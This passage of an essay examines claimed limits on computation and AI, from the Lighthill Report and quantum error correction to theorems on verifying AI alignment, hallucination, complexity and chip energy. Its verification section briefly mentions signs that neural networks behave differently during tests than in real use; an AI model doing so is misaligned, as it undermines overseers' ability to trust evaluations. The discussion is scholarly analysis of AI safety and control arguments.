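In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, who had never worked on AI, to assess the field. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, Lighthill (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, found disappointment almost everywhere. He considered machine translation the most notorious case. He singled out a general cause, the failure to recognise the *combinatorial explosion*, which is the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets bigger.

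Suppose a program searching for a plan has ten options at each step. A computer that checks a million plans a second can check every six-step plan in one second. Checking every twelve-step plan takes nearly twelve days, and every eighteen-step plan about 32,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only three more steps in the same time, so Lighthill was right that the combinatorial explosion quickly cancels out gains in computing power.

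The usual remedy is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that often points in the right direction. The computer scientist Roger Needham, who largely agreed with Lighthill, gave the example of travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going to London first. If a heuristic can rule out seven of the ten options at each step, only about 530,000 twelve-step plans remain, which the computer can check in half a second. The number of plans still grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking twenty-four-step plans would take more than three days. The heuristic may also rule out the best plan.

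Lighthill objected to heuristics mainly because people had to supply them. Chess programs had reached the level of a good English club player, but he thought the intelligence was in the formula that human experts had devised for scoring positions, and that the computer contributed mainly speed and reliability. He concluded that specialised programs could succeed if their authors put in enough human knowledge, but that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

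John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, responded to the report in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. He had also bet £250 that chess programs would do better by 1978, but lost when David Levy, a Scottish international master, beat the best program of the day.

Programmers eventually got around the combinatorial explosion in chess. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move, and at its best lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same work. Faster hardware also helped. Deep Blue reached master level largely through speed, examining roughly 200 million positions a second, although McCarthy had thought that playing at that level would probably require programs that could recognise general patterns.

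Learning removed the dependence on human experts. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and played against itself. It learned to score positions and suggest promising moves. It then beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Lighthill had reported in 1972, correctly at the time, that experts did not consider learning programs applicable to chess.

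Learning does much less for a problem that gives no sign of progress. A chess program can treat winning a queen as a step towards winning the game. But if someone is guessing the key to a good cipher, a key with one wrong digit produces the same sort of gibberish as a key with all its digits wrong. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. An attacker may find a flaw in the cipher that avoids the search, but can't make the search itself practical. (Whether every method must fail on some problems of this kind is a question for complexity theory.)

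Lighthill accurately described the combinatorial explosion, which is a permanent limit on blind search. He also saw that the programs of 1972 needed human guidance, but this was a limit of the methods then in use, and learning later removed it for chess. He reported a general view that nobody would develop a general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, which proved correct. He refused to speculate about anything later.

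According to the overview published online with Lighthill's report, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence in AI" in British universities and at the research council, which lasted almost a decade. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, objected that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their views, although the American effort was at least twenty times Britain's. But a forecast for the rest of the century was at least relevant to the council's decisions about what to fund in the 1970s.

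### Noise in quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a way for such a machine to factor large numbers quickly, which would let it break widely used codes. Many physicists doubted that anyone could build one, because even a tiny disturbance from outside can spoil a qubit. If each operation has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, a computation with 10,000 operations has about one chance in 22,000 of finishing without an error, and factoring a number of practical interest takes billions of operations.

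In their 1996 Physics Today article "Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?", the Paris physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond doubted that error correction would be practical with more than a few qubits. They knew the difficulties at first hand, and Haroche later shared a Nobel Prize for experiments on individual quantum systems.

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by making three copies and taking a majority vote. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown qubit, and measuring a qubit generally disturbs it. Qubit errors can also be of any size, whereas an ordinary bit is either right or flipped. These obstacles looked like an in-principle limit until Shor found a way round them in 1995. His code spreads the state of one qubit over nine and measures only comparisons between them, such as whether two neighbours agree. The results show where an error is without revealing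 the stored information. The measurement also turns a small, partial error into either no error or a complete one, which the machine can undo. As with the diffraction limit in chipmaking, people had thought a correct law ruled out more than it did.

The correcting operations are noisy too, so they could add errors faster than they remove them. In the late 1990s several groups proved the *threshold theorem*, which gives conditions under which the machine still comes out ahead. A simple version uses a code that fails only when two errors occur together. If the engineers apply the code to its own output k times, the remaining error rate is

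p_k = p_t(p/p_t)^(2^k)

where p is the error rate of the hardware and p_t is the threshold. If p is above p_t, each round makes things worse. If p is below it, the errors fall extremely fast. With a threshold of 1 per cent and hardware at 0.1 per cent, one round brings the error rate down to one in 10,000, two rounds to one in a million and three rounds to one in ten billion. If each round replaces one qubit with seven, three rounds take 343 qubits for every protected one, plus some helpers. Noise becomes an overhead, which engineers can meet by building more hardware.

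The theorem assumes that the error rate stays below the threshold as the machine grows and that errors don't strike too many qubits together. Only experiments can show whether real machines meet these conditions.

Google announced the best-known test in December 2024, and Nature printed the results in 2025. The company's Willow chip stored a single protected qubit in square grids of three sizes. Each step up in size cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, and the largest grid, which used 101 qubits, had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per correction cycle. If that improvement continued, about 1,460 qubits would bring the rate below one in a million. A team led by Harvard physicists reported a similar improvement in a short test with neutral atoms, which Nature printed in January 2026.

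Useful machines would have to be far larger. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million qubits could break the common RSA-2048 code in less than a week. A 2019 estimate he co-wrote was 20 million qubits, though for a run of only eight hours. Willow has 105 qubits. The gap is very wide, but better methods are reducing the number of qubits needed, and engineers are building larger machines.

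The mathematician Gil Kalai thinks that no amount of engineering will get the noise low enough for quantum error correction. In his view, small quantum devices without error correction are computationally very weak. In 2014, he and Guy Kindler proved that an ordinary computer can approximate the results of one kind of photon experiment once there is a fixed level of noise. Kalai argues that devices this weak can't produce the high-quality codes that error correction needs, because making the codes is harder than any task the devices can perform. He also expects errors in entangled qubits, whose states depend on one another, to be strongly correlated.

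This would be an in-principle limit, but it rests on a conjecture about how noise behaves in real devices. Google's results count against the conjecture, since errors fell as the grid grew, much as the theorem predicts. Kalai has urged caution about these results, and he and his colleagues have questioned the data from an earlier Google experiment. The result with atoms makes it harder to attribute the improvement to one company's methods.

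Google did find some correlated noise. In tests of larger versions of a simpler code, a burst of errors hit many qubits at once about once an hour, which would mean about 170 bursts in a week-long computation. On earlier chips, the bursts came about every ten seconds. Researchers traced those to cosmic rays, and design changes made them much rarer, as one would expect of an engineering problem. Kalai's case would be stronger if the correlations came from the computation itself and grew with the number of entangled qubits, regardless of changes to the chip.

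## Proofs about computation and what they rule out for AI

Gil Kalai's claim about quantum computers depends on how noise behaves, so experiments can count against it. Mathematicians have also proved theorems that hold for every computer program, which no experiment can overturn. People cite these theorems to argue that AI can't be made safe, or that it can't be made intelligent. The proofs are usually correct, but the arguments go wrong when someone applies them to a case they don't cover, as happened with Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons.

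The definitions in an impossibility theorem fix what words such as "program" and "safe" mean, and its assumptions describe the setting, for example a computer with unlimited memory. Its quantifier, a phrase such as "for every" or "there is", sets how many cases the theorem covers. Most misuse involves the quantifier. "For every verifier there is a program that it judges wrongly" does not imply the similar-sounding claim "there is a program that every verifier judges wrongly", just as everybody having a mother does not imply that one person is everybody's mother.

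Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the theorems that bear on AI into five groups: limits on deduction, limits on learning from data, causes with indistinguishable effects, trade-offs between goals, and problems that need too much computation. Their table also records how well each result is supported. It lists no proof for the claim that nobody can fully explain an advanced AI's decisions, and only a loose proof, "under degenerate conditions", for the claim that nobody can control such an AI.

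Yampolskiy's example of those conditions is an AI that carries out every order literally and is told "Disobey!" Whatever it does, it fails to carry out the order, so perfect control of this kind is impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof applies to humans, and even to a person's control over himself. No army could get a soldier to carry out that order either, yet armies control soldiers well enough to function. So any such theorem is worth checking to see whether it would also rule out human minds, or something that people already do.

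### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing's theorem on the halting problem has a short proof. Suppose there is a program H that, given any program p and input x, correctly answers "yes" if p eventually stops on x and "no" if it runs for ever. We can then use H to write a program D that takes a program p, works out H(p, p), and runs for ever if the answer is "yes" but stops if the answer is "no".

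When D is given its own text as input, it runs forever if H answers "yes" and stops if H answers "no". H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that records whether each book will ever have a sequel. An author can always make the catalogue wrong by reading the entry for her own book and doing the opposite.

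In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a verifier V could tell, for every program, whether it will ever issue a harmful command. To find out whether some program M stops on an input i, we could write a new program that silently runs M on i and then issues a harmful command. The new program issues that command exactly when M stops on i, so V would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some programs have it and others don't. It doesn't work for properties of a program's text, such as its length, which is easy to measure.

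The proof requires V to give a definite and correct answer about every program. If V may answer "don't know", all its other answers can be correct. Many programming languages come with a checker of this kind, which rejects a program unless it can establish that certain errors won't happen. Rice's theorem implies that the checker will also reject some harmless programs.

For any single program, a correct verifier trivially exists, because either the verifier that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "harmful" is right about it. This doesn't tell us which one is right, but it means that undecidability applies only to infinite collections of programs.

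However, a particular set of axioms can be too weak to prove that a safe program is safe. Imagine a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and issues a harmful command if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from those axioms. Programs like this exist, though an engineer would have to build one deliberately.

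### Can anyone verify an AI system?

Rice's theorem shows that no program can verify every program anyone could write, but a developer only needs to verify the system she is about to release. A common argument is therefore wrong to conclude from the theorem that, because an AI system is a program, nobody can verify that it is safe.

Melo and colleagues make this reply, and call "arbitrary" the key word. They count an AI as aligned if its outputs always satisfy a given test. Nobody has a method for deciding whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but engineers can build as many provably aligned systems as they like by starting with a few components they have proved sound and combining them only in ways that preserve that property.

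In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The team had designed the code with the proof in mind. The proof shows that software can be verified, but a language model is very different from seL4 because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Nobody has a formal specification of harmless advice to check a model against.

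Melo and colleagues begin with a simple neural network, which always finishes its calculation because it has a fixed number of layers. For an input of L bits, one could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output. But a message of 125 characters is 1,000 bits long, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs are far too many to check, the same number as in Joosten and Montoya García's divorce example. Melo and colleagues mention a shortcut that checks whole regions of inputs on which the network follows one simple formula, though a large network can have a vast number of these regions too.

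Their more practical proposal is a filter in which a judging program checks each output before the system releases it. If the output fails, the system gives a harmless stock answer instead, so the filtered system passes the test by construction. As they acknowledge, the main difficulty is then writing a good judge, and the guarantee is no better than the judge's test.

Melo and colleagues also worry about agents that loop forever. Developers can cut off a language model after a fixed number of steps, but an agent calls the model again and again until a task is finished. If it never stops, the judge never gets a final output to check. They therefore want a counter or something similar to force every system into a final state. They suggest a limit on the scale of 2⁸⁰ steps, which a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would finish in two weeks.

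Halting isn't enough to make safety decidable, despite the title of their paper. A program could accept a number n of any size, run M for n steps, and issue a harmful command if M has stopped by then. This program would always halt, but it would be safe for every n only if M never stops, so a verifier for such programs would again solve the halting problem. Safety is decidable for the simple neural network because it always halts and its inputs have a fixed length. Halting isn't necessary either, since seL4 can run indefinitely and still has a proof.

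In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that a single finite system can be checked at one moment. But an AI that rewrites its own code becomes a different system, so in his view a useful guarantee has to cover whatever it may become. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita uses this theorem to argue that checking finite machines one by one never yields a general method.

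He then applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting itself and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe program will remain safe after its next change. He argues that using a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI is also a general AI and needs its own supervisor.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats a safety certificate as permanent. But the theorem still concerns a method that must judge every possible rewrite. A designer could instead build a system that installs a new version only when it comes with a proof of safety, which a fairly simple program can check. Such a system would turn down some harmless improvements because nobody had a proof for them. (The proofs would also depend on axioms whose soundness the system can't prove for itself, as is true of the rest of mathematics.)

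Gumbau Mezquita counts this method as a sacrifice of generality because he defines a genuine general AI as one capable of open-ended self-modification. That definition nearly guarantees his conclusion. Humans can't rewrite their own brains at will, yet most people would call them generally intelligent. The theorem gives no figure for how much ability a system loses by accepting only proven changes, so that question remains open.

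Undecidability also does little to distinguish AI from other software. Joosten and Montoya García note that important questions about neural networks are undecidable, but so is the halting problem for ordinary programs. They see a practical difference, which is that engineers have many tools for proving things about ordinary programs and only "tentative starts" for neural networks. Nobody has shown whether better tools would close that gap.

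*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will display "undecidable and irreducible behavior". A laptop is also powerful enough, in the same idealised sense, that no general method can predict the behaviour of every program it could run, yet people routinely predict what their laptops will do. The theorems show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it will occur or whether it will be dangerous.

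Brcic and Yampolskiy think that probabilistic guarantees are attainable even though perfect ones are not. For example, if a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails fewer than one such trial in 1,000. This estimate applies to real use only if the trials resemble it. Joosten and Montoya García mention signs that neural networks behave differently during tests, in which case the estimate would not be reliable for real use.

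Sceptics about superintelligence also argue from undecidability. Walsh argued that no growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy agreed, but replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a system doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent. As far as anyone knows, humans can't solve them either.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case against general AI

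Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a much broader claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system with the range of human abilities, is mathematically impossible. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) summarises their argument as follows. The human brain is a complex system, and the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system, so nobody can make an AGI.

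Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, says the last step mixes two claims. One, which he calls the "Epistemic Cannot", is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems. The other, the "Logical Cannot", is that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot and give the halting problem as an example of what they mean by impossibility. But they offer no proof like Turing's, and most of their evidence is that existing methods fail. They consider whether someone might invent new mathematics, and answer that leaders in the field have ruled out the necessary revolution, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

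Newcomb limited his case against flight to known materials. Landgrebe and Smith's evidence would support a case against AGI that is similarly limited to known mathematics, but they go further and compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. That comparison fails because a perpetual motion machine would break the laws of thermodynamics, and they name no law that an AGI would break.

They come closest to a mathematical argument when they write that the results of even an approximate model of a complex system "will deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this as a point about computational complexity, but it sounds more like chaos, in which tiny errors grow very quickly. If an error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise gives only ten more days of accurate forecasts. Chaos may well limit how far ahead anyone can predict a particular brain, but building an intelligent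 machine doesn't require such predictions. Identical twins are both intelligent, even though their thoughts soon differ and nobody can forecast those thoughts for long.

Rapaport also denies that engineers have to copy the brain. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces a process in detail, from simulation, which only has to give the same results. He thinks that most AI researchers are aiming for simulation and that their system only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability. This seems right, and it removes the premise that the rest of the argument depends on.

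Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has. Rapaport would rather compare how many serious accidents self-driving cars and human drivers have. He quotes a 1985 argument by the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith that every model, including the models people think with, leaves out most of the world, and that nobody could act without leaving things out. Since humans are intelligent despite relying on incomplete models, such models don't make intelligence impossible.

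Landgrebe and Smith also thought it impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network that would respond appropriately in any conversation. Developers have since trained language models on much of the public internet, and these models can converse about almost anything, though they still make mistakes. If "any conversation" means every conversation, people fail the test too, because they often misunderstand each other.

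### Learning and hallucination

Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to programs however they are made. Other theorems concern learning from examples, which is how developers produce language models. The best known are the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, working with William Macready on the one about optimisation. They show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, including problems in which the past is no guide to the future. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some methods do better than others once the problems have more structure. The real world evidently has enough structure for learning to work, since children learn to talk.

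Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call *hallucination*. In "Hallucination is Inevitable" (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that no language model can avoid it completely. They treat a model as a function h that turns each question into an answer, and the truth as another function f. The model hallucinates if h(s) differs from f(s) for even one question s.

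The proof works much like Turing's. It starts with any list of models that a computer could generate, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and a list of all possible questions, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. It then defines the right answer to each question sᵢ to be different from the answers that the first i models give. The model h₅ therefore gets s₅ and every later question wrong, and every other model on the list likewise fails from its own number onwards. A computer could work out the right answers, but no model on the list gives all of them.

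The theorem is sound, but its "truth" is a function that Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli constructed to make the models fail. For every list of models, some such function makes them all fail, but this doesn't imply that the facts of chemistry or history do. The proof would also apply to a list of people, if a computer could in principle reproduce their answers. The paper also describes more natural tasks at which models fail, such as problems that take longer to solve than the model has time to run. These examples are better evidence about real systems than the theorem is.

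Their definition also, oddly, counts a model as hallucinating when it answers "I don't know", because that is not the right answer. In "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues treat this answer as an abstention instead. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a poor product, but it refutes the claim that every model must assert falsehoods.

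Kalai and his colleagues prove a more limited result about base models, which are trained only to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the text.

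Further training can teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and his colleagues propose telling the model a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t)

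by answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and answering pays only if the model is more than 75 per cent sure. Test designers could adopt this rule tomorrow. It wouldn't make models know more, but it would stop rewarding them for bluffing.

In "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a much broader claim, that nobody can create human-like intelligence by machine learning in a feasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a human might somewhat more often than a program that picks actions at random. They argue that a fast method for this task would also give fast solutions to problems that most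 experts believe have none. So even if the argument works, it depends on an unproved conjecture closely related to P ≠ NP.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption that the examples could follow any pattern at all. A method that could learn every pattern would also have to learn patterns designed to look random, which is unsurprisingly intractable. Human behaviour is one particular, highly regular pattern. Guerzhoy thinks anyone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in biases of real learning methods, which suit them to some patterns more than others.

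Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It leaves only a worst-case theorem about the hardest patterns, which may have no bearing on the pattern that matters. Human brains are also a problem for the claim, because evolution produced them by a kind of trial and error. A defender could answer that evolution took billions of years and countless organisms. That may be a good reason to expect the task to require vast resources, but supporting it would take an estimate of those resources, which a theorem about how difficulty grows doesn't provide.

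### Running time, proved and conjectured

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size n of the problem. The writer Ramez Naam used it to argue that AI won't rapidly improve itself. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence x takes effort proportional to x², and that a team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2. That AI can do twice the team's work in the same time, so it can build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. The next one reaches 3.36, and later ones approach 4 without passing it. If the difficulty rises faster than x², the limit is lower.

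The arithmetic is correct, but a limit that allows a machine to be four times as capable as the whole team that built it is not reassuring. The argument also assumes a fixed amount of computing, and doubling that amount doubles the limit. Nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing a mind grows.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes a more general version of the argument. In this version, most of the problems an intelligent agent faces are in difficult complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gains only slightly more from doing so. AI would therefore have only small effects. Gwern considers nearly every step of this argument doubtful or false.

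The theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but a system can do very well without perfect answers, as in chess. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and every known exact method takes exponential time on the hardest examples. Yet researchers have found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

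Worst cases matter more when an opponent chooses the problem. Gwern gives the example of Quicksort, a popular method of sorting lists. It's usually faster than merge sort, but an attacker who knows how it works can send it lists that make it extremely slow. Theorems about worst cases are therefore more useful to an engineer for assessing security than for predicting everyday performance.

Complexity theory also leaves out *constant factors*, the part of the running time that depends on the machine and the programming rather than on n. Two agents' running times can grow at the same rate even if one agent works a million times faster. Extra speed gains little where the work grows exponentially, as Lighthill saw, so the argument has some force there. But on a problem that grows as n², an agent that is a million times faster can handle a thousand times as many items in the same time. Even a small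 advantage can have large consequences if it decides who wins a contest or if the gains compound.

Many of the limits in these arguments are also unproved. Sorting is a case where a limit has been proved. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Sorting a million items this way therefore takes at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. But this bound covers only methods that compare items. A program can sort whole numbers of limited size without comparing them, by putting them into bins according to their digits.

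A conjectured limit has much less support than a proved one, even when experts trust it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two standard conjectures in October. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements, so researchers conjectured that nobody could lower the exponent. A similar conjecture held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps. Researchers built on both conjectures by showing that other problems were at least as hard as these two.

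The AI model Claude discovered the new, faster algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptography that relied on a related problem being hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result. Claude also checked the main theorems with the proof checker Lean.

The conjectures had seemed well supported, both by a long record of failed attempts to beat them and by proofs that certain kinds of method could not do better. For instance, any method for 3SUM that only tests simple weighted sums of three numbers at a time needs about n² tests. Those proofs are still correct, but they don't cover the new algorithm, which turns the problem into counting triangles in a network and counts them with a form of matrix multiplication that computes only the entries it needs. There was already some reason for doubt, because a method that may test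 sums of six numbers at a time can solve 3SUM with far fewer than n² tests, though this result counts only the tests and not the work of choosing them.

The new exponent for 3SUM is 1.9992. Compared with n², this reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers,

(10⁹)^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017

so the saving is about 1.6 per cent. To halve the work, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. A randomised version has an exponent of 1.998 and saves about 4 per cent at a billion. All this leaves out the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", so in practice the textbook method is still much faster. They expect others to improve the exponents.

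The supposed limit turned out to be wrong, but people who run these programs have no reason to change them yet. The result matters more for theory. Researchers used to explain why many other problems had no fast methods by showing that those problems were at least as hard as 3SUM. One such problem is deciding whether any three of n points lie on a straight line. Nobody has found a faster method for it yet, but the main reason to think none exists is gone.

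P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and a proof either way might change less than people expect. If someone proved that P = NP with a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, the method would be useless, because a problem with just ten items would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps. If P ≠ NP, the limit would apply to every ordinary computer. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson remarks that it would plausibly apply to human brains too. He adds that robots would "merely need to be smarter than us" to defeat humanity, with better rules of thumb than ours.

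## Calculations from physics: how far computers are from their limits

Complexity theorists count the steps in a calculation, but the number of steps a computer can carry out depends on energy, time and space. Physics sets limits on all three. To judge whether such a limit matters, one has to know which machines it covers and how far today's machines are from it, measured in the same units. For AI chips, two credible limits on energy use give estimates of the gap that differ by a factor of more than 70,000.

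### Landauer's bound and a current chip

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy it takes to erase a bit. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. They gain it as heat, and at temperature T the amount is at least

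E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A current example is Rubin, a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work) that went into full production in 2026. According to its maker, NVIDIA, it can perform 35 million billion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and it draws about 1,800 watts. Dividing the power by the speed gives 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. On NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre of these chips uses about 40 per cent more energy per operation, because it also powers other equipment.

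The chip's figure is about 18 million times Landauer's bound, but that compares a whole operation with a single erased bit. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes many transistors, and most of them overwrite what they held before. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a very well-designed chip has to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per operation. If each switch erases one bit, the headroom falls to a factor of 6,000 to 600,000.

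### The ceiling for today's transistors

Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. They gave each quantity in their calculation a plausible range, drew values at random, and looked at the spread of results. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule.

| Limit | Joules per 4-bit operation | Headroom above Rubin |
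|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound, one bit erased | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 18 million |
| Landauer's bound, 30 to 3,000 bits erased | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ to 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6,000 to 600,000 |
| Estimated CMOS ceiling | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 240 |

Most of the gap between Landauer's bound and the CMOS ceiling comes from reliability and the number of switches. A transistor that stored a bit with only the minimum energy would keep flipping by accident, because heat jostles its electrons. Making it reliable takes about 60 times the minimum energy, and each operation needs about 300 switches. Both figures come from the middle of the ranges that Ho and colleagues used. The chip also has to charge the wires between the transistors, which lowers the ceiling by another factor of four. The three factors multiply to about 72,000.

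Engineers can change some of this. Physics sets the thermal noise, but designers can choose how many errors to tolerate, and the number of switches depends on the circuit. The energy in the wires depends on their length, their capacitance (how much charge they hold per volt) and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022. There is more room to lower the voltage, since today's chips run at about 0.7 volts and Ho and colleagues allowed for as little as 0.1.

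The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, so the headroom could be anywhere from 50-fold to 1,200-fold. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) provides a rate for converting this into years. At that rate, Rubin's successors would reach the CMOS ceiling in about 16 years and Landauer's bound for a single bit in 50. Progress will probably slow as chips approach the ceiling, so the real dates are likely to be later.

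Even the nearer limit was not the binding constraint for chip buyers in 2023. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time, cost $30,000, ten times the roughly $3,000 it cost to power the chip for five years.

### Irreversibility, distance and heat

Landauer's bound is the minimum energy needed to erase information. It doesn't apply to a reversible computer, which erases nothing because it keeps enough information at every step to run the calculation backwards. Markov reports that experimenters have built superconducting circuits that run at 4 kelvin and use less energy than the bound, but the circuits apparently don't scale up. He also points out that ordinary chips lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and signal boosters. Wires and boosters already pass on their input unchanged, so reversible logic wouldn't recover that loss.

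Cooling an ordinary chip doesn't avoid the bound either. The bound is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature. The total is then 75 joules for every joule the chip dissipates, which exactly cancels the gain.

The CMOS ceiling depends on many more assumptions. Ho and colleagues left out reversible logic, analogue circuits, optical connections and designs that compute inside the memory. If engineers made any of these practical, they might exceed the ceiling without breaking a law of physics, much as networks with hidden units could do things that the theorems ruled out for perceptrons.

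Besides the diffraction limit, Markov's review gives another example of chipmakers getting past an apparent limit. Designers had thinned the insulating layer in a transistor to a few atoms, so current leaked through it. According to Ho and colleagues, leakage grew from about 0.01 per cent of the power used for switching to roughly 10 per cent. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap, which assumed a flat transistor, predicted that leakage would dominate power use by the end of the decade. Engineers then greatly reduced leakage by reshaping the transistor into an upright fin with the controlling electrode wrapped around it.

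Heat ended the rise in clock speeds. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. Manufacturers kept their processors between 1 and 6 gigahertz and put more processing units on each chip. A slower unit can run at a lower voltage, so several slow units do more work per joule than one fast one if programmers can divide the work between them.

The speed of light limits how much faster a job can be done by dividing it among processors. At the H100's clock speed, light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle, and signals in wires are slower. As Markov describes, in t steps a signal on a flat chip can reach a region containing at most about t² processors. Each of them can take at most t steps, so together they can do at most about t³ steps of work. A job of a trillion steps therefore takes at least about 10,000 steps from start to finish, however many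 processors are used. In a solid block of processors, the total is about t⁴, and the minimum falls to about 1,000 steps. Markov considers this one of the few reasonably tight limits, but calls the basic limits on energy very loose.

### Dettmers and Fu on the end of scaling

In December 2025, two specialists in making AI run efficiently disagreed about how much further computing could improve. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that digital computing is close to its physical limits. A week later Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, replied that today's systems are nowhere near their limits. Both make good points, but some of their claims that sound like physics are about money or methods.

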